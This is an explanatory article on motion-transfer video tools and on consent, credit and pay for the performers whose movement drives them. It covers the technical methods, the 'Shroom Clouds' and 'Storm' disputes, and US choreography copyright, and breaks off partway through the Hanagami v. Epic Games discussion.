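# Consent and compensation for performers whose body movement drives synthetic video

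## How a performer's movement ends up in a synthetic video

In motion transfer, a user supplies a recording of someone dancing, fighting or acting and a picture of a different person or an invented character, and software generates a video of the pictured figure making the recorded movements. University researchers had produced convincing dance videos this way by 2018. By 2026, commercial video generators included motion transfer as an ordinary feature, and developers promoted it for film, animation, advertising and short social videos. The movements nearly always came from a person who had performed them on camera. Whether that person must be asked, paid or credited depends on copyright law, rights in performances and likenesses, and contracts, and how these apply depends on exactly what the software copies.

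### The people involved

A single synthetic video can involve up to five people. The driving performer is the person whose recorded movement the software copies, and the recording is called the driving video. The choreographer composed the steps and may also be the performer. Someone else may have filmed the performance and posted the video. The target is the person or character shown making the copied movement. The user of the tool chooses the driving video and the target, and may never have met any of the others.

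Two terms for targets recur in union contracts. A digital replica is a digital version of a specific performer, which a producer uses to make performances that the performer did not give. A synthetic performer is AI-generated and is not a replica of any specific person. Both terms describe the figure on the screen, but the driving performer may not appear there.

### The 2018 method, step by step

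An early method, from *Everybody Dance Now* (Chan, Ginosar and colleagues, 2018), is the easiest to follow. It transferred a ballerina's performance from a YouTube clip to synthetic video of a graduate student who knew nothing about ballet. Later tools have replaced most of the components but follow the same basic steps.

The Berkeley team first filmed the target and four other people for at least eight minutes each, doing a range of standard moves with no particular dance in mind. They used that footage to train an image generator to draw one specific person in whatever pose a stick figure showed. They didn't have to collect training pairs separately, because every frame of the target's footage already contained both a pose and a picture of him in it.

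Next they used an existing program called OpenPose to estimate the horizontal and vertical position of each joint in every frame of the ballerina clip. These positions make up the pose sequence. The researchers plotted them as points, joined the points with coloured lines, and used nothing else from the clip.

The stick figure then had to fit the target, a step called retargeting (the word matters again in video-game contracts). A driving performer who is taller in the frame, or who stands further up it, would otherwise produce a giant or a levitating student. The team used the ankles to judge how near the camera a person stood, and the distance from ankles to nose as the person's height. For each frame they computed

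$$\text{scale} = (1-p)\,r_{\text{far}} + p\,r_{\text{near}}$$

Here $p$ is the driving performer's position in that frame, judged by the ankles. It is 0 at the performer's farthest point from the camera, 1 at the nearest, and a fraction in between. The two $r$ values are the target's height divided by the driving performer's height at the near and far positions. Suppose the ratio is 0.8 up close and 0.9 far away. Halfway between, the scale is 0.85, so the skeleton shrinks to 85% of its size with its feet still on the floor. A matching formula moves the skeleton up or down the frame.

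The method scales every bone by the same number, so a long-legged dancer still yields a long-legged stick figure, only a smaller one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method ignores differences in limb length.

Finally, the generator took the fitted stick figures and drew the student in each pose. It produced frames in consecutive pairs to reduce flicker, and a second, smaller network sharpened the face. In side-by-side tests, online participants judged the results more realistic than those of an earlier pose-transfer method 83.3% of the time. Loose clothing and hair came out badly because the stick figures didn't represent them, and the team had asked the people they filmed to wear close-fitting clothes and tie long hair back. When OpenPose failed to detect an arm, the arm was also missing from the generated student.

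The researchers converted the performer's movement into a stick figure because joint positions keep a person's "motion signatures" while "abstracting away as much subject identity as possible". These aims conflict if a motion signature is enough to identify the performer.

The people the team filmed as targets signed release forms, and the researchers published that footage as a first-of-its-kind dataset that others could legally use for training and motion transfer. Driving videos, by contrast, "can be easily collected online", they wrote, and the restriction they placed on a single-dancer clip was that the camera stay still. Besides the ballerina clip, they drove their targets with the movements of Bruno Mars and the ballet star Misty Copeland. A year later, *Dance Dance Generation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) took eight target videos and sixteen driving videos from YouTube instead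 of filming targets, and added landmarks for the face, hands and feet to the pose it copied.

### Tools that start from one picture

The 2018 system needed minutes of footage and a new round of training for every new target. Current tools need one picture and a driving video, because they build on large video models that can already generate video of people moving.

*Wan-Animate* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a free model from Alibaba that still extracts a skeleton for the body. For the face, it replaces landmarks, which lose subtle expressions, with cropped images of the driving performer's face. The face on screen is supposed to be someone else's, so the developers compress each crop into a short string of numbers. During training, they rescale the crops, shift their colours and add noise to keep the driving performer's looks out of the output. The software also improves retargeting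 by working out a separate length ratio for each limb, and it can first redraw both people in a standard arms-out pose to measure them better.

The *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's Kling team, describes a tool that handles body, face and hands as separate streams. It separates the motion from the driving performer's physical build, so an adult's movement can animate a child or an animal. It also models what an action means ("facepalm", "clapping") along with its geometry, which helps when two bodies are too different to match joint by joint.

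Developers measure and advertise how closely a synthetic video follows the driving performer. In Kling's evaluation, judges compared videos for 150 pairings of a picture with a driving video, partly on whether the output replicated the "trajectory and amplitude" of the original movement. On this criterion, Kling beat Runway's Act-Two by a wide margin (a ratio of 3.32, where 1 means a tie) and roughly tied with a rival called Dreamina, at 1.05. These are the company's own figures, but it probably wouldn't invent a near-tie with a rival, and the result suggests that by early 2026 more than one product could copy movement about equally well.

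Motion transfer no longer needs a specialised tool, because general video generators now accept a clip as one of several inputs. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) can use a video purely as a motion reference, either alone or with an image of the character who should perform the movement.

### Replacing the person in existing footage

The same software can be used in two ways, which *Wan-Animate* calls animation and replacement. In animation, the ordinary case, the target's picture supplies the character and background, and the driving video supplies only the movement and expression. Replacement keeps much more of the original recording. The software cuts the performer out of the driving video and fills the gap with the target making the same moves, while the room, camera work and light stay. An extra component adjusts the target's lighting and colour to match the scene.

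Here the developers advise against retargeting. If the original performer leans on a table, changing the arm's length would leave the hand in mid-air or inside the table. Without retargeting, though, a target with a very different build may come out deformed, because the skeleton still has the original performer's proportions.

The table sets out what passes from the driving performer into the finished video in each case.

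| Part of the performance | Stick-figure method (2018) | Animating a new character (2025–26) | Replacing the person in footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of the joints | Kept, resized as a whole | Kept, resized limb by limb | Kept, normally at original size |
| Timing | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Expression and fingers | Only what the stick figure shows | Expression kept; fingers in the better tools | Expression kept |
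| Build | Limb proportions partly carried over | Mostly dropped | Partly carried over |
| Facial identity, hair, clothes | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Setting and camera work | Dropped | Usually dropped | Kept |
| Name | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

None of these systems takes a name as an input, so the credit in the last row appears only if the user types it in when posting. The row above it matters mostly to the person who filmed the clip, whose framing and lighting are kept in only one of the two modes.

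"Dropped" is also a little strong for the face, because keeping identity out of the output takes deliberate work, such as the noise and colour shifts. The Alibaba team describe identity leakage as a risk they had to design against. Some tools pose a similar risk because they represent the driving performer as a three-dimensional figure whose surface carries the performer's body shape along with the movement. This is one reason the Alibaba team preferred a bare skeleton.

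### Three uses of recorded movement

Motion transfer is only one way to use a recording of a performer's movement, and the others affect the performer differently.

A driving video is one identifiable clip that produces one identifiable output. Anyone who has both can compare them side by side and see that the movements match step for step. The ballerina's case is an example.

The older business uses stored motion capture data, which records a performer's movement, traditionally with markers or sensors on the body. Performance capture records the acting, usually body, face and voice together, to animate a character. Some contracts treat motion capture and performance capture separately. Most video games still depend on capture sessions, according to *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), an article by the investigative newsroom The Markup on how dancers in California see the technology.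 Dancers who worked on Ubisoft's *Just Dance* have described online how the game combines their movements with motion technology. Ubisoft would not comment on its use of software to simulate or augment dance.

This use differs because the data outlasts the session and can be used for purposes the performer never had in mind. A mild example is *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark from Stanford and Peking University that tests whether people in AI-generated video move plausibly. *HumanScore* set its thresholds using 100 laboratory recordings of 17 people from a public dataset, so their movement became part of the standard for judging thirteen commercial and open video generators. The benchmark doesn't put their performances into new videos, but the same kind of file can also drive a synthetic character.

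The third use is as training data, and it involves by far the most performers. *OmniDance* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected every public video from about 500 dance creators on TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, choosing people with more than 50,000 followers as a sign of quality. The videos were cut into 630,000 five-second clips, and six stages of selection and filtering left about 300,000, or a little over 400 hours. The stages check things such as picture quality, whether the dancer is visible and whether there is only one, but none concerns permission. The resulting model starts from a picture and generates dance from music, text or both, without a driving video.

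The practical difference for a dancer is that a generated step can rarely be traced to any one person's clips, which make up a tiny part of such a dataset. The dancers The Markup interviewed differed in how much AI copying worried them. Zion Harris, who has toured as a backup dancer with Bad Bunny, called copying from social media "definitely a big worry", but he gets work by posting there and saw no way to stop. Nadia Arambula, who teaches folklórico in San Diego, was content to let AI companies scrape her performances because she doubts a machine can connect with an audience. Emma Andre, a choreographer in the Bay Area, said they would probably post less if AI began to imitate their favourite styles.

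One product can combine these uses. The Alibaba tool was trained on skeletons extracted from a large collection of videos of people, and it generates video that follows the movement in whichever clip the user uploads.

### Whether text alone can replace the driver

If a video generator could produce the Macarena from a text prompt, the performer whose movement drives the video would matter much less. The Markup tested whether generators can do this and describes its method in *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026).

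The reporters wrote nine prompts, each for one dancer doing one dance: the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, the chicken dance, the sprinkler, the Renegade and Apple dances from TikTok, a Jalisco folklórico dance, a movement from the Horton modern-dance technique, and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians. They ran each prompt once, late in 2025, on OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3, for 36 videos in all. A reviewer marked every video pass or fail on six questions:

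- whether the subject danced at all
- whether it was the dance requested
- whether the subject's appearance stayed the same
- whether the motion was physically realistic
- whether the setting matched the prompt
- whether the camera matched the prompt

A second reviewer helped when needed. Dancers who knew the cultural forms checked the videos of those dances, and the reporters compared the pop dances with YouTube clips.

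None of the 36 videos showed the requested dance, though 35 showed somebody dancing. The other, from Kling, showed the lower half of a body doing side lunges. Eleven videos had inconsistencies, such as limbs that liquefied and re-formed or a head that turned independently of its body, but these were rarer and harder to spot than in similar tests in late 2024. Emily Clarke, a Cahuilla tribal member, said none of the bird-dance videos came close. Andre found Veo's Horton dancer "staggeringly lifelike", although its movement was wrong.

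This is a small test. Zero successes in 36 videos is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8% if the videos are treated as independent, but they were not, because there were only nine dances. The reporters used the same style of prompt for all four models and did not try starting from an image. They did try spelling out the steps one by one, but the videos got no more accurate.

Researchers have tested newer systems since, but on different questions. *TMD-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of generators on 100 prompts that asked for music and dance together. An AI judge scored Sora 2 at 0.91 out of 1 for following the video instructions and Veo 3 at 0.86. But the share of musical beats with an accent of movement close by was only 0.16 for Sora 2 and 0.22 for Veo 3. It is hard to say how bad that is, because the results include no human dancer for comparison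 and the AI judge rated the same videos as matching their music well. In *HumanScore*, where the prompts include ballet, real footage scored 96.2 out of 100 for plausible movement and the thirteen generators scored between 74.8 and 92.6. That score does not measure whether a figure is doing the right dance.

The Markup left out dedicated motion models, which generate a moving skeleton instead of a finished video, and thought they might do better. *DanceCrafter* (April 2026) found general-purpose motion models still inadequate for producing detailed dance from text, and attributed this to a shortage of dance data. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (November 2026) found that ordinary video generators did better than dedicated motion models, especially on complex actions such as walking while talking on the phone and carrying a coffee. These findings make it less likely that The Markup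 missed a better tool, and suggest that video generators have been catching up.

None of these later tests asked for a named routine, so they neither confirm nor overturn the result. The models The Markup used already have successors, and the best generator of December 2026 may be able to do the Macarena. A famous dance is the easy case, though, because thousands of clips are labeled with its name. A routine choreographed last week has no name to put in a prompt, so a user who wants it reproduced count for count still has good reason to upload a video of someone dancing it.

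## Who contributes to a copied movement, and what each might be owed

The person dancing in an uploaded video is often not the only one with a stake in it. Two disputes that reached the music press in October 2026 show how the interests of the performer, the choreographer, the filmmaker and the target can differ. One is about part of a music video by the rapper A$AP Rocky, and the other is about AI copies of "Storm", a dance film by the French duo GENER8ION and the Swedish rapper Yung Lean.

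### The "Shroom Clouds" accusation

A$AP Rocky's single "Shroom Clouds" came out on 19 October 2026, and he directed its video with Aisultan Seitov and Pietro Biz Biasia. According to Stereogum's *A$AP Rocky Accused Of Plagiarizing Part Of AI-Assisted "Shroom Clouds" Video* (2026), the plagiarism dispute concerns psychedelic tunnel imagery at 2:25 that looks remarkably like a 2019 clip. Ari Fararooy and a visual-effects artist known as Cache Bunny directed the older clip, which features the German parkour athlete Jason Paul. They shot it on a GoPro Fusion, a camera that records in every direction at once.

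Cache Bunny made the accusation in Instagram Stories the following weekend, writing that Rocky's team took the clip without asking, then "fed it into AI and changed Jason to ASAP Rocky". The main evidence was that the team had left "our original grass and shadow intact". Cache Bunny also posted the two videos side by side, Washington reported in *A$AP Rocky Faces Plagiarism Accusations Over “Shroom Clouds” Visual* (2026).

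Leftover grass and a leftover shadow would be strong evidence that the production started from the 2019 footage, but weaker evidence of how it used that footage. Both a motion-transfer tool in replacement mode and ordinary compositing, where an editor removes one figure and pastes in another, would leave them in place. The online critics Washington cites allow for either method.

Whether Paul is a driving performer depends on how the video was made. If software redrew him as Rocky, then Rocky's figure is making Paul's moves, and Paul is a driving performer. If an editor pasted in separately filmed footage of Rocky, none of Paul's movement is left (apart from the shadow, if it is his), and the production reused only the filmmakers' work. The posts that Stereogum quotes are mostly about the footage. The claims that matter most to a performer are that the video also copies movement sequences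 and that Paul himself has joined the accusers. The evidence for them is weak, because they come from gen-ai.news' *Videographers Claim ASAP Rocky Used AI to Rip Off Their Work* (2026), a short summary of a report by the photography site PetaPixel.

Stereogum quotes no reply to the accusation from Rocky or his co-directors. It quotes an interview from before the video came out, which Johri published as *A$AP Rocky on ‘Don’t Be Dumb’ Disc 2 and Rap’s Future* (2026). In it, Rocky said he prefers to do things himself, "practically", and gave stripping the vocals from a song to get the instrumental as an example of a handy use for AI. He was talking about music, so he neither admitted nor denied anything about the video.

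Three parts of the accusation therefore remain allegations: that nobody gave permission, that AI software processed the clip, and that Rocky's figure makes Paul's movements. Anyone who watches both can see the resemblance, and the video's YouTube credits do list "AI Artist: Spike and Red" and "AI Artist: Ces".

### The copies of "Storm"

The "Storm" case leaves less to argue about, because the people making the copies want viewers to recognise the original. GENER8ION, the duo of filmmaker Romain Gavras and musician Surkin, released the film on 24 April 2026. Yung Lean plays the bully of a boarding school with no teachers, and the story ends with the whole cast dancing in a single shot. He stands smoking in the middle of the dancing boys, who number 66 according to Stereogum's *Romain Gavras Addresses Slop Copies Of GENER8ION & Yung Lean "Storm" Video* (2026). The dance magazine Fjord Review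 describes the main movement as a mix of gestures, largely from the waist up, with arms and hands circling the head.

The choreographer was Damien Jalet. The architecture magazine METALOCUS also lists his assistant, Zoey Hollinshead, and four second assistants: Max Cookward, Leo Merrien, Valentin Beaufils and Mattéo Masson. The credits Knight (2026) printed with *Gener8ion 'Storm' by Romain Gavras* name about 60 dancers, including Noah Bruyninckx, Kennedy Mukadi, Vilim Poljanec, Lewis Cooke and Faye El Hadji Mbaye.

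The copies put other figures in place of Yung Lean and the boys. Gavras told the magazine Vulture that his daughter showed him his first one, which had dogs in it, and that he found it cute. Later ones used Elon Musk, Kim Jong-un, Hitler and Jeffrey Epstein. Vulture traced many of them to Genjutsu, a tool that the AI video company Higgsfield released in late August.

Gavras said the trend "made me sad for all the people who put in so much work", and that it could make even good work look lame. He has looked into suing, according to ROMBO Magazine's *Romain Gavras Says AI Copies of "Storm" Miss the Point* (2026), but he would have to track down anonymous users one at a time. Several AI companies asked him for a licence to "Storm", and he refused on principle. He thinks the copies fail because they lack Yung Lean's swagger and the "interior life" of someone who dances or even just smokes, though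 he wouldn't predict how things will look in a year.

In these accounts, Vulture interviewed Gavras, and the AI companies made their offers to him. Jalet and the dancers, whose movement the copies reproduce, appear mainly as the people he is sad for.

### Four sets of interests

| | "Shroom Clouds" | "Storm" copies | What they may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving performer | Jason Paul, if his movement was kept | About 60 dancers, and Yung Lean | Paid work, and a say in where their movement appears |
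| Choreographer | Probably Paul himself | Damien Jalet | Credit and control over the steps, whoever performs them |
| Filmmaker | Ari Fararooy and Cache Bunny | Romain Gavras | A licence fee, and control over the footage and its look |
| Target | Rocky | Dogs, babies, grandmothers, Musk, Hitler and others | Control over their own likeness |

The choreographer's interest is in the composition. When GENER8ION restaged "Storm" live at the MTV Video Music Awards in September, the show used Jalet's choreography regardless of who was on stage. Only the people who appear in the April recording have a performer's interest in it. How far copyright protects composed steps is a separate legal question. In parkour, athletes usually work out their own runs, so one person is often both performer and composer.

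A filmmaker can have a grievance even if nobody reuses their footage. In May 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, posted a promotional video with at least six shots that match the Beastie Boys' 1994 video for "Sabotage". The experts quoted in OPB's *Did FBI Director Kash Patel use AI* (2026) thought AI had most likely re-created them. The FBI video mainly borrowed camera angles and set-ups. In "Shroom Clouds", too, Cache Bunny's tunnel effect is much of what makes the clip distinctive, and the filmmakers' claim looks stronger than Paul's.

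The target can benefit from the video or have a complaint of their own. Rocky co-directed the video he appears in. Musk presumably never agreed to dance in a school blazer, and he could object that a video shows him doing something he didn't do. A dancer from "Storm" could object to the same video because it shows someone else doing what the dancer did, and Musk's consent would not resolve that objection.

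Filmmakers and performers don't always want the same thing, so asking a filmmaker for permission doesn't establish the performer's consent. The AI companies asked Gavras to license "Storm" and he refused, but a 20-year-old dancer with rent to pay might have preferred the fee. Whether any of it would have reached the dancers depends on the contracts they signed.

### The argument for asking and paying the driving performer

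People in dance have complained about missing credit, pay and consent for much longer than motion transfer has existed. Dance Magazine's *How are Dance Artists Using AI* calls the field's relationship to all three "already-broken", and describes data companies that want to profit from dancers' "embodied knowledge". The complaint can be turned into an argument with four premises:

1. Performing the movement is skilled work.
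2. The synthetic video depends on that performance.
3. The user gains from the video.
4. The performer loses paid work, or loses control over where the movement appears.

The conclusion that the user should ask the performer and pay them depends on a further principle, which often goes unstated. The principle is that a person who gains from someone else's skilled work, and leaves that person worse off, owes them a say in its use and a share of the gain. Asking gives the performer back control and payment makes up for lost work, so an objection can defeat the case for payment without defeating the case for asking.

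### Skilled work and the custom of imitation

The claim about skill is easy to accept in the case of "Storm". Gavras wanted young people who didn't look like dancers, so that the dancing would be a surprise, and Jalet held many auditions to find them. Jalet then built the dance with four of them, then five, and so on, in preparation Gavras called "almost military", according to Wallpaper's *Gener8ion's future is dark, funny and strangely beautiful*. The search took two months and the dancers rehearsed with Jalet for three days, according to ROMBO Magazine. They needed about 15 attempts to get the single shot right.

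Many driving videos show movement that takes little skill. A ten-second social media dance is often popular because anyone can learn it in an afternoon. But film extras are paid to walk across a street, so performers seem to earn a fee for the work itself, with skill mostly affecting the amount.

A more serious objection is that dance has always spread by imitation. People learned the Charleston without asking its inventor, and people who post dance challenges on TikTok want others to make their own versions. If a teenager can dance the steps herself for free, it isn't obvious why she should ask before copying them with software.

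One reply is that the teenager has to learn the routine herself, gets some of it wrong, and ends up with a performance of her own. The motion-transfer user reuses the existing performance, down to its timing. Cache Bunny made a similar distinction, wondering why Rocky's team didn't "license the clip, or make their own version inspired by it".

Early in 2026, an app called Baby Dance AI Video filled TikTok with videos of babies performing the same routine to a 1998 dance track. The Daily Dot's *Real will always win* (2026) reported that people responded by learning the routine and filming themselves and their children doing it. The article describes the routine as choreographed by the app. But an app that gives every baby the same moves most likely works from a stored recording. If so, a dancer performed the routine first and was not credited for it.

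This reply protects the driving performer but not the choreographer, whose steps are copied either way. It is also weaker for dance challenges, where the dancer has already invited everyone to join in. A user who animates her grandmother's photo with a challenge dance could fairly think she has accepted that invitation, but a company that uses the same clip in an advertisement could not.

Defenders of credit reply that the custom of free imitation was never as harmless as it sounds. In the 1920s the Black choreographer Buddy Bradley created routines for white Broadway stars, and the programmes didn't name him. In 2019 Jalaiah Harmon, a 14-year-old Black dancer from the Atlanta area, made up the Renegade, one of the dances that The Markup later asked video generators to produce. People with far larger followings made it one of the biggest dances on TikTok, and few viewers knew it was hers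 until newspapers wrote about her early in 2020. A year later *The Tonight Show* had the white TikTok star Addison Rae perform viral dances, several by Black creators, without naming the creators on air. That summer many Black creators on TikTok refused to make up a dance for a new Megan Thee Stallion single.

This history shows that a dance can make careers while the person who composed it gets nothing, and that this has happened to Black dancers repeatedly. People did all of that copying with their own bodies, so the history doesn't show that copying by software is especially wrong. It most directly supports giving credit, since Harmon's name was missing from the dance while others got the attention and opportunities. It gives much weaker support for paying the dancer for every copy, which few defenders of credit ask for. Motion transfer makes the problem worse because it drops the dancer's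 name by default.

### Whether joint positions are only facts

One objection to the claim that the video depends on the performance is that the software extracts a pose sequence, which is a list of measurements. The position of a dancer's left elbow in frame 212 is a fact, like the temperature at noon, and people are generally free to use facts. On this view, the user has taken information about the performance but not the performance itself.

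Each joint position is a fact, but enough of them together add up to the performance. A stick figure with 18 joints has 36 coordinates, which at 30 frames a second makes 1,080 numbers for each second of dancing. A digital sound recording is also a list of facts, 44,100 air pressure measurements a second on each channel of a CD, but hardly anyone concludes from this that the singer has no claim. In both cases, people want the numbers because they can play them back and get the performance.

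The objection does hold where nobody can play a movement back. For example, the *HumanScore* threshold for how far knees normally bend doesn't help anyone copy one person's dance. The objection also partly applies to training data, to the extent that a model learns general patterns and doesn't reproduce particular clips.

Another reason to doubt that a video depends on its performer is that the performer may be replaceable. Thousands of people have filmed themselves doing the Macarena, and a user could drive a video with any of their clips. That should make the price low, as it does for other work that many people can do, but not zero for the person whose clip the user picked. Many performances are harder to replace. Only one group of people, for example, has performed "Storm" in that single unbroken shot.

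Gavras thinks the copies miss the swagger, and The Markup found that most of the dancers it interviewed also thought AI can't capture the culture, pride and improvisation in dancing. If they are right, a copy takes less than a performer might fear. Yung Lean is the clearest example, because he hardly moves and a pose sequence of a man smoking would record almost nothing of what Gavras values in him. The boys around him are in a worse position, because their part consists largely of coordinated arm and head movements, which the tools copy well.

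### Who gains, and how much

If the accusation about "Shroom Clouds" is true, a star gained striking images for a commercial release. The gain from the "Storm" copies is harder to identify. An anonymous user who turns the boys into dogs may get some views and a laugh, partly because of their own joke. Higgsfield has a more obvious interest, since a viral trend advertises its tool. That suggests the principle should apply at least as much to the company that sells the tool as to the person who uses it.

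Users sometimes say that the performer also gains, through exposure. That has some merit for an unknown dancer who is credited wherever the clip is shared. But "Storm" was already popular. According to Wallpaper, it had more than 14 million YouTube views by the time GENER8ION's London exhibition opened in June, more than two months before Genjutsu came out. The dancers also aren't named on a video of Hitler, and they may not want to be.

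### Lost jobs and lost control

Many reuses don't take work from anyone. Nobody would have hired 66 dancers, a choreographer and a film crew to make a video of grandmothers in a boarding school. Without the software, the video wouldn't exist and the dancers would have earned no more. This seems true of private jokes and most fan videos, and it defeats the argument that the user owes the performer lost wages.

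It fails for commercial work, where there would often have been a job or at least a fee. A production that wanted a figure moving like Paul could have hired Paul, hired someone else who does parkour, or licensed the clip. The licensing requests Gavras received show that some AI companies expect to pay for such material. Gavras told Wallpaper that music videos have "no viable economy", and that he pays for his own by directing commercials. He worked on "Storm" for free. Where the original paid so little, a licence fee for later uses might be a large share of what the performers could earn from it.

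Loss of control can matter even when no paid work is lost. A dancer may not want their movements to animate Jeffrey Epstein, for example. The reply is that no viewer would connect the dancer with the video, since the face and name are gone. That weakens the complaint about reputation, but it doesn't answer the dancer who knows whose movement it is, or Gavras's complaint that a flood of bad versions cheapens the original for people who see it later. How much weight these complaints deserve is a matter of judgement. People often parody films without asking, and most of us think that's fine even when the director hates it.

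### What asking costs

Even someone who accepts all four premises can object that asking performers for consent is impractical. At ten minutes each, finding and writing to the 66 boys in "Storm" would take a user 11 hours, for a joke that took a few minutes to make, and one refusal would stop it. If other accounts have reposted a clip several times, the user may never find the dancer. If the rule is always to ask, most people will either ignore it or give up on videos that harm no one.

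The cost of finding and contacting a performer is a fair excuse for a teenager with a phone, but it becomes less convincing as the budget grows and doesn't excuse the productions with the most money. Fararooy's 2019 post was still on Instagram, where commenters found it within days and began tagging Rocky. A production with three directors and several credited AI artists could have messaged Fararooy.

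For small uses, the companies that make the tools could ask for permission. Higgsfield could license a routine once, for a fee that reaches the performers, and let thousands of users drive videos with it, so nobody would have to write 66 letters. Licensing would also help with the user anonymity that stopped Gavras from suing, because Higgsfield can be identified. Higgsfield would have to accept refusals, though, and Gavras has already refused. Users could still upload "Storm" themselves, so licensing would protect its dancers only if the company also blocked the clip.

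## When choreography is protected by copyright

A company that wanted to license the dance in "Storm" would first have to find out whether anyone owns it, and who. US copyright law did not list choreographic works as a protected category until the Copyright Act of 1976. Before that, a choreographer could register a dance only as a "dramatic composition", which excluded dances without a story or emotion. The owner of a choreographic work now controls who may copy it, adapt it, sell copies of it, or perform or display it in public. Someone who uses motion transfer to copy a protected dance and posts the result probably does several of these things.

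### What counts as a choreographic work

Congress never defined "choreography". The usual definition comes from the Compendium (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021), the manual the office's staff use to decide which works they can register. It describes choreography as connected dance movements that someone has composed and arranged to form "a coherent whole".

Copyright doesn't protect a single dance step or a short routine of a few movements with small variations, even if nobody has done it before. The U.S. Copyright Office compares steps to words and musical notes, which everyone needs to make new work. A choreographer can still build a protected work out of unprotected steps. In one of the Office's invented examples, a choreographer could register a complex stage production that includes a lot of social dancing, but not the adapted social dance on its own.

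Social dances, including ballroom, folk, line, square, swing and break dances, are also outside copyright. The Copyright Office reasons that the public performs these dances for its own enjoyment, whereas skilled dancers perform choreography for an audience. Protecting social dances would also be impractical, because if someone owned a line dance, every wedding guest who danced it would be infringing.

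The U.S. Copyright Office also refuses to register athletic moves, exercise routines, yoga, and choreographed productions that don't involve a dancer's movement. In a 2012 policy statement, it concluded that copyright protects a creative arrangement of movements only if the result is choreography, pantomime or another kind of work that Congress listed. Courts have ruled similarly. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a sequence of yoga poses was a process, which copyright doesn't cover. The fitness entrepreneur Tracy Anderson has since lost an appeal against her rival Megan Roup and has only a contract claim left, according to a report that Currier reproduces.

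The table applies these criteria to movements mentioned so far. The answers are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these dances.

| Movement | Choreographic work in the US? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The group dance in "Storm" | Very likely | Long, composed, and rehearsed for an audience |
| The Renegade | Doubtful | Short, and members of the public perform it themselves |
| The baby-dance routine | Doubtful | Short and simple |
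| The Macarena | No | Social dance |
| A traditional folklórico dance | No, though a new staging might be | Folk dance |
| Jason Paul's parkour | Probably not | Feat of physical skill |
| A film fight or stunt | Probably not | Not dance |

The last two rows matter a lot for motion transfer because fights and stunts are among the movements users most want to copy. If Rocky's team did transfer Paul's run onto Rocky, choreography law would probably give Paul no claim. Ari Fararooy and Cache Bunny would still have a claim, because a film is copyrightable even when the movement in it is not. Acting without words has a better chance of protection because pantomime is its own protected category.

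The Office also requires that a dance be made by a human for human performers. Users can't avoid the law by replacing the dancers in Damien Jalet's "Storm" with dogs, because the work they are copying was made for people.

### Recording and registering a dance

Copyright begins at fixation, when the choreographer, or someone acting with the choreographer's permission, records the dance in enough detail for others to perform it. The record can be a video, dance notation or a sufficiently precise written description. An improvised dance qualifies only if someone records it. *Square Dance* (Whiting, 2012) argues that the requirement suits dance badly, because video loses much of a work's nuance and notation is expensive. Fixation is rarely an obstacle in motion transfer, which requires a driving video, but a clip filmed without the choreographer's permission doesn't count.

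Benesh, one of the notation systems the Office accepts, uses stick figures that resemble a pose sequence. In *Horgan v. Macmillan* (1986), the estate of George Balanchine sued over a book of photographs of his *Nutcracker*. The trial judge found no infringement because nobody could recreate the ballet from still pictures, but the appeals court in New York held that photographs could infringe. A pose sequence records far more of a dance than a book of photographs does, so a user would have trouble arguing that the software extracted only data.

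Choreographers own the copyright in a work without registering it, but the owner of a US work can't sue until the Copyright Office has acted on an application. The Supreme Court held this in 2019 in *Fourth Estate*, a case about news articles. The date of registration also affects how much the owner can recover. An owner who registers before the copying starts, or within three months of publishing the work, can ask for statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. An owner who registers later has to prove an actual loss or the copier's profits, both of which may be close to zero for a joke video with a few thousand views.

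### The early Fortnite suits

The registration rule decided most of the first lawsuits over dances copied in the video game *Fortnite*. Its maker, Epic Games, sells "emotes", short animations that a player's character can perform. Starting in late 2018, several performers sued, including the rapper 2 Milly over the Milly Rock, Russell Horning (known as Backpack Kid) over the Floss, and the actor Alfonso Ribeiro over the Carlton, which he danced in *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The Copyright Office refused to register the Carlton as a choreographic work because it considered the dance a simple routine.

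IPWatchdog's *Copyright for Choreography* (2020) recounts that 2 Milly dropped his case after the *Fourth Estate* decision. Horning and Ribeiro dropped theirs too, so no judge in these suits decided whether a viral dance is choreography. The saxophonist Leo Pellegrino instead sued mainly over his likeness. Adi Robertson of The Verge reported that in 2020 a Pennsylvania judge dismissed seven of Pellegrino's claims and let one for false endorsement continue.

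### Hanagami v. Epic Games

Kyle Hanagami, a Los Angeles choreographer, had a stronger case because he had composed a long routine and registered it. In November 2017 he posted a video of the five-minute dance, set to Charlie Puth's song "How Long". In August 2020 Epic released an emote called "It's Complicated", priced at about five dollars. Hanagami registered the choreography the following February and sued Epic in March 2022.

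Dancers measure routines in counts, usually one per beat of the music. The video has about 480 counts because five groups of dancers perform the same 96 counts in turn. The emote has 16 counts, and Hanagami alleged that Epic copied four of them, which last about two seconds.

The share copied depends on the total used for comparison. Four counts are less than 1% of the 480 in the video, about 4% of the 96 different counts Hanagami composed, and 25% of the emote. The four counts recur at the chorus. The appeals court says in one part of its opinion that they occur ten times and in another that they occur eight times, so they take up 32 or 40 counts, about 7% or 8% of the video.

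The trial judge dismissed the case in August 2022. He treated choreography as a series of individual poses, which no one can own. He also thought the four counts were too short to protect on their own, and Loeb & Loeb's *Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc* (2022) notes that he likened them to the Floss and the Carlton. He then compared the whole five-minute dance with the emote and found that the poses, settings and performers differed, and that the two shared nothing creative apart from the four counts.

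The Ninth Circuit reversed this decision on 1 November 2023. Judge Richard Paez (2023), in *Kyle Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc*, wrote for three judges that reducing choreography to poses is like reducing music to notes. Nobody owns a plié, a tempo or a transition, but a choreographer can own an original selection and arrangement of them. The elements that may count in the comparison include:

- body position, shape and action
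- transitions and use of space
- timing, pauses and energy
- canon (dancers repeating a phrase one after another), motif, contrast and repetition

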